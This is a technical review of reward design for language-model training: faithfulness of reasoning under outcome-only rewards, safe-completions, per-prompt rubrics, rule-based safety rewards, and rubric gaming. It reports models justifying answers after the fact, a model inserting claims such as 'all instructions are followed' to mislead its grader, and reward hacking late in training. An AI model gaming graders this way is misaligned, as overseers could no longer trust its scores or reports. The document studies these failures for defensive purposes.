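Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested what happens to written reasoning when the reward covers only the final answer. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), captures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens (word fragments), force the model to answer, and record the probability p(k) that it gives to the answer it reached with the full reasoning. Then they average the difference from the final probability:

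CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p(k), p(T))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. An agent that chose to delete based on the folder's name alone and justified the choice afterwards would have a CIR near zero.

The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the reasoning with the answer removed and predicts the answer, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise.

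The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, which means that the model's answer was mostly settled before it started to reason. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the tasks where both ended low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well, scoring 5 points higher on average. On the others, reasoning added 18 points.

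A grader who read the low-scoring reasoning would learn little about why the model chose its answer. The proportions probably won't carry over to current agents, because the puzzles have a single right answer and the model is far weaker, but the mechanism might. If a folder's name is enough to earn the reward, the score does nothing to keep an agent's reasoning connected to its decision.

Yu and colleagues found two fairly easy fixes. The first, tried on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, was to fine-tune the model on 64 explanations written by o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, before reinforcement learning. CIR then ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. The second was to add CIR or SR to the reward, which generally raised both measures and kept accuracy the same. This reward is strictly a mixed score, but the added part tests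 whether the reasoning affects the answer or is enough to recover it, so unsound reasons can pass as well as sound ones.

A model could also inflate SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers checked the results with a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. The stricter version would suit interpretive choices less well, because good reasoning about them partly involves going over the instruction's wording.

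### When outcome-only training teaches checking

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to grade solutions to maths problems. Each model reasons in writing, marks each step of a solution as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards only that last prediction.

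The step marks improved anyway. After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 without special training, and an older model trained on human step labels scored 56.5. The improvement depended on written reasoning. In a separate comparison, a model that reasoned before marking the steps gained 13.9 points from the training, while one that gave only the marks gained 0.7.

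Fan and colleagues derive a condition for this kind of transfer. Write R for what the model has worked out internally before it starts writing, Z for its written reasoning, Y for the true validity of each step, D for whether the solution is correct, and e for the model's error rate on D. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information the reasoning carries about the steps. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the reasoning begins, H(e) is the entropy of the error rate, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew whether each step was valid.

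When a model can tell the outcome immediately, H(D | R) is small and the reasoning doesn't need to carry information. Yu and colleagues explain their puzzles in much the same way, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

H(D | Y, R) is much larger for interpretive choices than for mathematics, where valid steps nearly settle whether the answer is right. In the worked case, a model can reason flawlessly to A and the person will still have meant B with probability 0.4. That leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome that has at most 1 bit to begin with, so the inequality guarantees at most 0.03 bits of information about the reasoning steps. This is only a lower bound, so some checking ability could still develop, but there is little reason to count on it.

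The results on agent tasks support the same conclusion. This training raised accuracy at finding an agent's first mistake by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, which Fan and colleagues attribute to a weaker link between individual steps and final success. The transfer can fail even in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its step-checking peaked early and then got worse.

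### Rewarding outputs that suit more than one reading

Developers can also design a behaviour score so that less depends on the interpretive choice. OpenAI did this in the safety training for GPT-5, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Its earlier models learned to judge from the prompt whether a request was harmful, and then to comply or refuse. That often meant guessing the user's purpose from the wording. The researchers asked o3 twice for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, wording the prompts differently. It answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the more suspicious-sounding one.

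The newer method, safe-completions, scores the reply:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors run from 0 to 1 and depend only on the prompt and the final response. A dangerous response scores zero, however helpful it is. A safe response can score well by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. When given the neutral prompt, GPT-5 declined to provide the firing details, pointed to safety standards and licensed technicians, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. That gives a professional some help while giving an attacker very little, so the model doesn't have to work out which of them is asking.

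To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses as safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version more helpful in 30%. But the safe-completion version did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that also focuses on the quality of safe responses.

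Safe-completions relies only partly on scoring behaviour, because it keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment, which fine-tunes the model on reasoning that refers to the written policy. The experiments therefore don't show what the output reward would achieve alone. The helpfulness factor also gives credit for well-reasoned refusals, so the model's stated reasons affect the score.

The agent could likewise move the test folder, old_fixtures, to an archive outside the release instead of deleting it. If that earned 0.7 whichever reading the developer meant, it would beat acting on A, and it would beat asking whenever the penalty for a question was more than 0.3. But many instructions have no such middle course. An agent told to pay "the usual supplier", when the accounts show two, has to choose one or ask.

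## Writing a rubric that states a prompt's intended reading

Checking whether a folder still exists tests only one requirement. Most instructions contain several, and no simple program can tell whether a report is accurate or an invitation sounds friendly. A per-prompt rubric extends the behaviour score to these cases by dividing what the person meant into separate criteria.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process at Meta, from writing rubrics to training a model on them. (This is a different team from the He and colleagues who measured disagreement over Anthropic's principles.) The benchmark has 1,645 conversations, each with a rubric of up to 20 criteria for the final response.

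### From the prompt to the criteria

The writer first collects the prompt and its context: earlier turns, standing instructions from the developer and, for an agent, the files it could have read. For one AdvancedIF criterion, the grader must check whether the model replaced two hikes from its previous answer. The grader can't judge this from the last message alone, so it receives the full conversation. In the test folder case, the context includes the folder listing and the project notes.

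Next, the writer states the intended reading in a sentence or two. For AdvancedIF, experts at the data company Surge wrote the rubrics for their own prompts, so they knew what the prompts meant. Other people then reviewed each rubric over several rounds. Suppose the developer in the folder case meant "remove the leftover temporary files, but keep everything the tests load, including old_fixtures."

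The writer then turns this sentence into criteria. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses yes-or-no questions, chosen so that a response is acceptable exactly when every answer is yes. Each question should test one thing and, where possible, have an objective answer. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a criterion gives ten points for a summary that is "clear and sufficiently detailed" without defining what counts as clear. A threshold, an example or a decision rule would fix it.

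A rubric for the folder might have five criteria. The verdicts below are for the careful agent, which read in the notes that a script rebuilds old_fixtures and deleted the subfolder along with the temporary files. In its final message, the agent named the script and listed everything it had deleted.

| Single-reading rubric | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. old_fixtures and its contents still exist (essential) | No |
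| 2. No temporary files remain in the test folder | Yes |
| 3. Every test still exists, with the same contents | Yes |
| 4. Nothing outside the test folder has changed | Yes |
| 5. The final message lists everything the agent removed | Yes |

A rubric writer who works from the instruction alone may just repeat it as questions. To avoid this, Viswanathan and colleagues showed a language model several responses of varying quality and asked it to list the ways they could fail. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints, a model trained on these checklists met every constraint in 75.3% of cases, compared with 72.8% for a model trained on checklists drawn directly from the instruction.

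Language models can write rubrics well if they have a reliable source for the intended reading. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on medical prompts and tested it on HealthBench, which scores clinical conversations against criteria written by physicians. The small model scored 35.9% when another model wrote the training rubrics with access to a reference answer, 32.0% when that other model had no reference answer, and 34.8% when people wrote the rubrics. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", worked less well than rubrics written for each prompt.

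### Choosing a grader

A program can check some criteria, but others need a reader. Viswanathan and colleagues used a large language model as judge, averaged 25 of its scores for each criterion, and added a program wherever the criterion allowed an exact check. When the criterion was whether a translation was in Spanish, the program gave full marks to both a correct sentence and a jumble of several languages, while the judge gave the correct sentence 95.2 and the jumble 0.

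Model graders are unreliable at counting. One AdvancedIF prompt asks for a party invitation with only five exclamation marks. He, Li and colleagues print two invitations to show that their trained grader leads to better results than an untrained one, but even the better invitation has ten exclamation marks. A program can check criteria 1, 3 and 4 of the folder rubric by comparing the files before and after, and a model can check criterion 5 by comparing the final message with the command log.

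The wording of the grader's instructions matters too. The prompt in *Autorubric* (2026) presents one criterion at a time and labels it as describing something good or bad. Without that label, a grader could easily award credit to a response that meets a criterion such as "does not mention the risks". The prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) tells the grader to accept the right concept in different words, but not to fill gaps in the response itself. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that checking many criteria at once is cheaper but less accurate, and that a majority vote over repeated judgements helps, with diminishing returns.

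### Combining the verdicts

Write v₁ to vₙ for the verdicts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two common rules are

all-or-nothing = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

share of criteria met = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The careful agent failed only the essential criterion, so all-or-nothing scoring gives it 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0, while scoring by the share of criteria met gives it 4/5 = 0.8. An agent that kept old_fixtures but forgot to list one deleted log file would also get 0.8 by share, although its fault is much smaller.

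Weighting the criteria helps only partly. Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, then divide the points earned by the points available. Even if criteria 2 to 5 were all optional, the careful agent would still earn 1.2 of 2.2 points, or 0.55. A simple alternative is to multiply the essential verdict (0 or 1) by the share of the other criteria met. The careful agent would then score 0, and the agent that forgot to list a file would score 0.75.

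All-or-nothing scoring can instead make success too rare to learn from. Methods such as GRPO compare several responses to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above average. A model that meets each of ten criteria half the time, independently, meets all ten in about one response in a thousand. In 98% of groups of 16 responses, every response would score 0, and the model would learn nothing from them.

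Grading errors also affect the two rules differently. If a grader is right about each criterion 90% of the time, independently, a response that meets all five criteria passes the all-or-nothing test only 59% of the time. A response that fails one criterion passes 7% of the time. The all-or-nothing rule therefore withholds many deserved rewards but gives few undeserved ones. Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that undeserved rewards often do more damage in reinforcement learning, so this may be a good tradeoff.

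He, Li and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model, with each rule. The all-or-nothing rule gave the better average on AdvancedIF, 58.1% against 53.6%. But the benchmark favours that rule because it counts only responses that meet every criterion, and rewarding the share of criteria met did 8 points better on instructions carried over from earlier turns. The paper also reports 55.7% for an equal mix of the two rules, but the three category scores for that mix average only 52.8%.

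*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) tested both kinds of reward on three smaller models and found that neither was consistently better. On IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check, Qwen3-4B scored slightly higher when rewarded for the share of criteria it met (84.3%) than when rewarded only for meeting all of them (83.0%). Llama3.2-3B fell from 70.6% to 68.2% with the share reward but rose to 76.2% with the all-or-nothing reward.

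The researchers' method keeps the score for the whole response and adds a signal for individual tokens. A second model predicts how relevant each token is to each criterion. The relevant tokens get a positive signal if the response meets the criterion and a negative one if it doesn't. In the folder case, most of the penalty under criterion 1 would probably fall on the delete command, and the final message would be largely unaffected. Compared with the two ordinary rules, the method raised the proportion of responses that met every criterion by 2.5 points on average and the share of criteria met by 1.6 points. It took 8.5% more computing time.

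### Checking the grader against people

A grader that misapplies a criterion will train the model on that misreading, so the developer should compare the grader's verdicts with people's on each criterion. To train their grader, He, Li and colleagues had Surge's expert annotators judge responses against rubrics and justify each verdict. They fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these judgements on about 5,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with a reward equal to the share of criteria on which the grader agreed with the annotator.

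They measured the grader's agreement on new cases by F1. Both false positives and missed positives lower F1, and a perfect grader scores 1. The grader's F1 rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after fine-tuning and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 without this training.

Other graders appear to do better on measures that are easier to interpret. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters agreed with two of the researchers on 89.3% of 664 criteria, an agreement score of 0.76 after correcting for chance. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini, the best of the four graders it compared with experts, gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. The 97.2% measures only stability, which a grader could also achieve by applying the wrong reading every time.

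An overall agreement figure can also hide a grader's errors on the criteria that matter most here, which are those that depend on the interpretive choice. In the folder rubric, a grader could always be wrong about criterion 1 and still reach 80% agreement by being right about criteria 2 to 5. Developers should therefore report agreement on the interpretive criteria separately.

### What training on rubrics has achieved

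For the main AdvancedIF experiment, Surge's experts wrote the training prompts and a fine-tuned model wrote the rubrics. Training raised Llama 4 Maverick's average score on the benchmark from 51.4% to 58.1%.

| Share of responses that meet every criterion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Complex instructions in a single turn | 60.7% | 66.4% |
| Instructions carried over from earlier turns | 51.0% | 56.4% |
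| Instructions in the developer's system prompt | 42.4% | 51.5% |

The score on MultiChallenge, a separate benchmark of long conversations, rose from 37.4% to 40.3%, while the IFEval score rose only from 89.9% to 90.0%. o3-mini graded AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, so those gains depend on a grader that agrees only moderately well with people.

In early experiments at Meta, the model misled the grader by adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. He, Li and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean response without oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete response whose last sentence isn't cut off. Without these criteria, the model answered a request for number jokes for a kindergarten class with jokes, notes on how each one met the requirements, and several rewritten versions of the set. They say the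 two criteria fully solved the problem, but they give only examples, not counts, so systematic studies of such gaming provide better evidence.

Viswanathan and colleagues saw something similar. Their model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so they added a criterion to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly. With checklists for 130,000 real user instructions, they raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 71.4% to 75.3% on FollowBench and from 78.1% to 84.1% on InFoBench, another instruction-following test. Checklists were the only source of feedback they tried that improved scores on all five of their benchmarks, though a conventional reward model (a model trained to predict which responses people prefer) did much better on AlpacaEval, one of the five. Grading took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors.

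Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a judge that gives each response a mark from 1 to 10. Their best method gave the judge the rubric and had it choose a single mark, which worked better than adding up weighted verdicts. It beat the judge without a rubric by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench and 7% on a set of hard science questions. The advantage was smaller against a judge that had a reference answer.

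### When the prompt has more than one defensible reading

We can learn little about judgement calls from these results, because He, Li and colleagues avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions. If a rubric fixes one reading of an ambiguous prompt, every judgement call that went the other way counts as an error.

One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics shows how easily this happens. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends a cautious partial dose of about 150. The rubric makes "about 150" essential, so a response that argued for a different partial dose would fail the criterion however good its argument.

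The problem is common in question answering too. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A²Search* that 27.6% of the training questions in MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several steps of research, have more than one valid answer, although the dataset lists only one. They collected alternative answers from five search models and kept those that a majority of four other models judged to have enough evidence. Their reward counts any accepted answer as correct and penalises omissions and unsupported additions.

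The folder rubric can accept both readings if criterion 1 covers what makes deletion defensible. The table scores the same response as before.

| Either-reading rubric | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. old_fixtures still exists; or files available to the agent before the deletion described a way to restore it; or the agent announced the deletion beforehand and gave the developer a chance to object (essential) | Yes |
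| 2. No temporary files remain in the test folder | Yes |
| 3. Every test still exists, with the same contents | Yes |
| 4. Nothing outside the test folder has changed | Yes |
| 5. The final message lists everything the agent removed and how to restore it | Yes |

The careful agent now scores 1 under both rules, instead of 0 and 0.8. An agent that deleted failing tests would still fail criterion 3.

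If criterion 1 required that the developer can restore the folder, the careful agent would fail whenever the script had broken without anyone noticing, and the rubric would again penalise bad luck. The announcement also has to come before the deletion. Otherwise, an agent could destroy the only copy of a file, admit it afterwards and still pass.

This is still a behaviour score, so an agent that relied on the folder's name also passes criterion 1 if the notes happened to describe the script. A further criterion could require the command log to show that the agent opened the notes, but the reasoning itself would still be unscored. The rubric also scores keeping and deleting the folder equally. A developer who knows that most people want to keep it can add an optional criterion with a small weight, though this slightly penalises a defensible choice.

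Either-or criteria can reward incoherent responses when the readings differ in several places. A response might meet one criterion under the first reading and the next under the second, without fully satisfying either reading. It is safer to write a complete rubric for each reading, score the response under each, and keep the highest score. The judge prompt in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) could be adapted for this, since it is used to score an answer to an ambiguous question from 0 to 10 under one stated interpretation.

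When the task is to answer a question, the model can cover several readings at once. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, use the example "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Their model writes out each interpretation with its own answer. For ambiguous questions, the reward is the fraction of accepted answers that the model finds. For clear questions, it is the fraction of the model's answers that are correct. Finding one of two accepted answers earns 0.5, and so does adding a needless second answer to a clear question. An agent can't cover both readings of the folder request, because it must either delete the folder or keep it.

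Developers can also rewrite the prompt until only one reading remains. *QUBRIC* does this using the key points of a known answer. Without those key points, the rewriting model often invented references to specific documents or editions that nobody could check. Narrowing the prompt makes grading more reliable, but it removes the ambiguity from which a model could learn to make interpretive choices.

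### Who decides the reading

Rubric writers won't always agree on what a prompt means. The person who wrote the prompt is the best authority on what they meant, but a poor judge of what others could have gathered from the text, because they already know the intended reading. A second writer who sees only the prompt and its context can help judge this by independently writing down what they think it means.

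If the two readings match, a single-reading rubric is fair. If they differ and both are reasonable, the rubric should accept both. If no careful reader could have recovered the author's reading, the developer should repair or drop the prompt. A panel can help with close cases, but it should vote on whether each reading is defensible, since voting for a single winner would bring back the original problem.

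The prompt's author is often unavailable. Viswanathan and colleagues took their instructions from WildChat and used the same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to write the checklists and judge the responses. If the model misread an instruction, it could make the same mistake in both roles, and the mistake would not show in the scores. Using different models for the two jobs reduces that risk. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has models write criteria from five roles, including user, domain expert and linguist. In one of its examples, about the word "huli", the criteria cover whether the response deals with several possible meanings.

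Some disagreements about a prompt's intended reading are policy questions. For example, whether an agent may delete recoverable files without asking affects thousands of prompts, and if each annotator decides separately, the model will learn an inconsistent rule. The people responsible for the specification should decide such questions once and tell every rubric writer. In other cases, the rubric should record who chose the reading and which alternatives they rejected, so that a reviewer can reconsider the choice if good models keep failing the same criterion.

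## Turning a written policy into yes-or-no checks

Even when every rubric writer knows about a policy decision, each must still apply it prompt by prompt. A developer can instead write the decision into the reward once. OpenAI did this for safety training, as Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. OpenAI's annotators had been filling gaps in the instructions with their own preferences. For example, when ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some favoured replies with a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

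### From the policy to the propositions

The method starts from two documents, a content policy and a behaviour policy. The content policy sorts requests into categories. The paper's version covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and separates unsafe requests from borderline ones, such as a request to classify a hateful text. The behaviour policy assigns each category one of three response types. In a hard refusal, the model briefly apologises and says it can't help. In a soft refusal, it acknowledges the user's emotional state before declining. It complies with requests in all other categories.

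The researchers then broke the behaviour policy down into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response. The effect of a proposition depends on the response type.

| The response... | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains disallowed content | Ranks lowest | Ranks lowest | Ranks lowest |
| is judgemental | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | No set rule |
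| encourages professional help | Undesired | Required | No set rule |
| asks for more information | Undesired | Undesired | No set rule |
| refers to a policy, law or ethical code | Undesired | Undesired | Undesired |
| fully answers the request | Unacceptable | Not used | Desired |

Ranking rules order responses by their combinations of these values. For a hard refusal, a response with every required feature and no unwanted ones ranks first, and one with minor style flaws comes next. A proposition marked "no set rule" in the table doesn't affect the ranking, but it can still receive a weight later.

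A grader model answers yes or no to each proposition, using a prompt that contains the relevant policy wording and some examples. The reward uses the grader's probability for "yes", so a doubtful case gets a value between 0 and 1. To tune these prompts, the researchers labelled 518 model responses by hand. Average accuracy on this set rose from about 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4. The 94% may be slightly too high, because the researchers had revised the prompts to fix mistakes on the same set.

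### From rankings to weights

The rule-based reward is added to the score from an ordinary reward model, which in the main experiments had learned only how helpful people found a response:

total(p, c) = RM(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

Here p is the prompt, c is the completion, RM is the reward-model score, each φ is a feature such as the probability that a proposition is true, and each w is its weight.

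Suppose the model writes two refusals of the same request. The reward model scores the first 1.5 and the second 1.0. The grader assigns a probability of 0.9 that the first contains judgemental language and 0.1 that the second does. The weight on that proposition is −2.

| | Reward model | Rule-based part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First refusal | 1.5 | −2 × 0.9 = −1.8 | −0.3 |
| Second refusal | 1.0 | −2 × 0.1 = −0.2 | 0.8 |

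The order flips, so training now favours the refusal that doesn't lecture the user. A weight of −0.5 would have been too weak, because the refusal that lectures would still have scored higher, 1.05 to 0.95.

To find suitable weights, the researchers had a model write four completions for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one response with the disallowed content. The ranking rules fix the correct order, and the fitting procedure minimises the average of

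max(0, 1 + total of the worse completion − total of the better one)

This loss is zero only when the better completion scores at least one point higher than the worse one. In the example, the loss is 1.5 without the rule-based part and zero with a weight of −2. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. When the researchers set the weights by hand, the trained models generally refused more safe requests.

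### How well it worked

Mu and colleagues compared three large models: one trained only for helpfulness, one trained with extra safety rankings from human annotators, and one trained with rule-based rewards. Team members judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. The F1 score in the last column is the harmonic mean of the other two scores.

| Training | Free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
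|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The lead over the helpful-only model is small given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points. The difference is much clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, where 69% of the helpful-only model's responses were safe by the method's own propositions, compared with 96% for rule-based rewards and 99.8% for human feedback. Rule-based rewards produced slightly fewer safe responses than human feedback, but far fewer needless refusals.

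The first version of the human-feedback baseline refused every safe prompt in the evaluation, because the annotators' rankings for safe requests included too few examples of bad refusals. The researchers discovered this only after training and then added refusals to the data by hand. A mistake in a proposition is quicker to fix, since a corrected grader prompt applies to all the data at once.

### Where interpretation enters

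The grader doesn't decide what type of response a request calls for, because the category has already settled that. One of the paper's example prompts asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. Suppose an automatic labeller took "stealing" to mean theft and filed the request under criminal advice. The grader could then judge every proposition correctly, and the reward would still favour a short apology over good advice on base-running. The misreading would have happened before the checks ran. (The model trained on human feedback did refuse this question.)

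Human annotators agreed with 85% of the automatic labeller's "comply" labels, 90% of its "hard refusal" labels and 96% of its "soft refusal" labels, which works out to disagreement over the response type on about 12% of prompts. Some of these prompts must be judgement calls, but the reward treats each label as certain. A developer could score a response to such a prompt under both defensible response types and keep the higher score, as with separate rubrics for separate readings. Disallowed content would still rank lowest under either type.

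Judgement calls within a category mostly don't change the answers to the checks. Suppose a teacher asks for a summary of a slur's history "for my class", and one response suits teenagers while another suits undergraduates. Both comply and neither is judgemental, so the reward model decides between them, for reasons nobody can inspect. The exception is the proposition that a response is complete and accurate, because the grader has to interpret the request to judge it. The largest grader was also least accurate on this proposition, at 83%, compared with 99.6% for threatening language.

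Two of the propositions could make interpretive choices harder to examine. Asking for more information counts against both kinds of refusal, so if the labeller has already decided that a request is criminal, a model that is unsure loses reward for checking. Referring to a policy, law or ethical code counts against all three response types, and a hard refusal should contain nothing beyond the refusal. Training on these rules therefore discourages the model from stating reasons that a grader could assess.

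### What came next

According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to keep using them. With GPT-5 in August 2025, it moved to the safe-completions method, which doesn't depend on a choice between complying and refusing. Yuan and colleagues explain that each prompt still has a safety category, which determines the specification used to judge the response. A misclassified prompt can therefore still be judged by the wrong specification. The test in the policy on wrongdoing also changed, from whether the user was seeking instructions to whether the response would make harm materially easier. The user's intent still matters when it is explicit, so the model should refuse someone who says they want to blow up a building.

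*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) derives fixed checks from a much broader document, Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The researchers used a language model to turn the constitution into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. Each criterion covers one behaviour, and a higher score always means more of it. Harsh feedback and soft feedback are therefore scored separately, not as opposite ends of one scale.

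The researchers had three open-weight models rank responses in light of the constitution, then fitted weights that predicted each model's rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but Gemma 3 12B's fitted weight for it was positive. Because the researchers could see this weight, they could replace it with a penalty. The trained model's ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user had said they liked it. OpenAI's method is less prone to this problem because its rankings come from written rules rather than a model's interpretation of a constitution.

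Their way of grading sycophancy is especially relevant to interpretive choices. A model may agree with a user out of flattery or because the user is right, and the response alone often doesn't show which. The grader compares it with fresh responses to the same prompt without the user's opinion. A similar test could separate the careful agent from the guessing agent in the test folder case. If the developer renames old_fixtures to sample_data and updates the notes to match, an agent that relied on the notes should still delete it, while one that went by the name probably won't. This score uses only behaviour, but it needs several runs, and someone has to work out beforehand which cue to change.

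Gaebler and colleagues tested their weights on political lean, helpfulness, sycophancy and gender bias, so the results don't show whether the constitution's criteria on interpreting instructions would work equally well. They also trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring responses from a fixed pool. Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the checks, and a model might find ways around them.

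Other recent work keeps the general design but changes what the grader assesses. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten fixed areas of harm, each with its own grader prompt, and compares the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe". *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) combines several safety scores with fixed weights and gives its grader guidelines for both the model's reasoning and its final answer. The grader's scores were closer to those of human annotators when it had the guidelines.

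### Fixed checks or per-prompt rubrics

Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *ARES*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with a fixed list of general criteria such as accuracy and clarity, and once with a separate rubric for each question.

| Benchmark | Fixed list | Per-question rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 45.97 | 41.45 |
| WritingBench | 39.19 | 38.24 |
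| IFEval | 45.66 | 54.88 |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 51.79 | 52.69 |

The per-question rubrics have a higher average only because of IFEval, whose instructions are checkable. Without IFEval, the fixed list would lead by 52.8 to 52.3. This makes sense, because a general criterion such as clarity doesn't cover specific requests that vary by user, such as writing three paragraphs or using no commas.

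The HealthBench result conflicts with that of Gunjal and colleagues, whose fixed list performed worse. They attribute this to general criteria that miss each prompt's particular requirements and likely mistakes. The two teams used different models and training data, which may explain the difference. Both results are only indirect evidence about rule-based rewards, because OpenAI's propositions describe narrower behaviours than either fixed list and change with the response type.

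Fixed checks suit a rule that should apply in the same way to thousands of prompts, particularly if the rule may change, because the developer can edit one proposition and refit the weights instead of revising thousands of rubrics. The grader's accuracy is also easier to measure, since the same proposition recurs across prompts, whereas a criterion written for one prompt may appear only once. Per-prompt rubrics suit cases where the difficulty is working out what a particular person meant. Mu and colleagues expect their fixed-check method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay.

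Many tasks need both fixed checks and a rubric written for the prompt. In the folder case, "asks before an irreversible deletion" and "lists everything it removed" can be fixed checks for every agent task. Whether "clean up" includes old_fixtures belongs in the rubric for that prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines criteria for each prompt with a separate overall score. Its grader must not infer unstated intent, so whoever writes the criteria has to state anything the instruction only implied.

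*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) offers a way to derive prompt-specific checks from a general list. A language model picks the items that could apply to a prompt and rewrites them in specific terms. Each new check keeps the number of the item it came from, so if it penalises a defensible reading, a reviewer can work out whether the fault lies in the general rule or in how the model adapted it.

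## Recognising when a model games its rubric

A rubric, whether fixed or written for one prompt, lists only some of what makes a response good. Early in reinforcement learning this hardly matters, because a model that improves on the listed criteria usually improves on the rest too. Later, it can keep improving on the listed criteria without improving on the rest. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, two graders scored its answers to unfamiliar HealthBench questions: GPT-4o mini, which also supplied the training reward, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both scores rose until about step 240. Then the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training grader's kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger grader's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

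A developer who watched only the training reward would have seen steady progress. Rubric gaming has three main causes, which need different remedies. The grader may credit criteria that the response doesn't meet, the rubric may omit something important, or the scoring formula may let minor points make up for missing the essential one.

### Graders that give credit too easily

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the grader's contribution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and on science rubrics, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. On the untrained model's responses, the weak grader (GPT-4o mini) agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the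 criteria that the training grader had just started to credit:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

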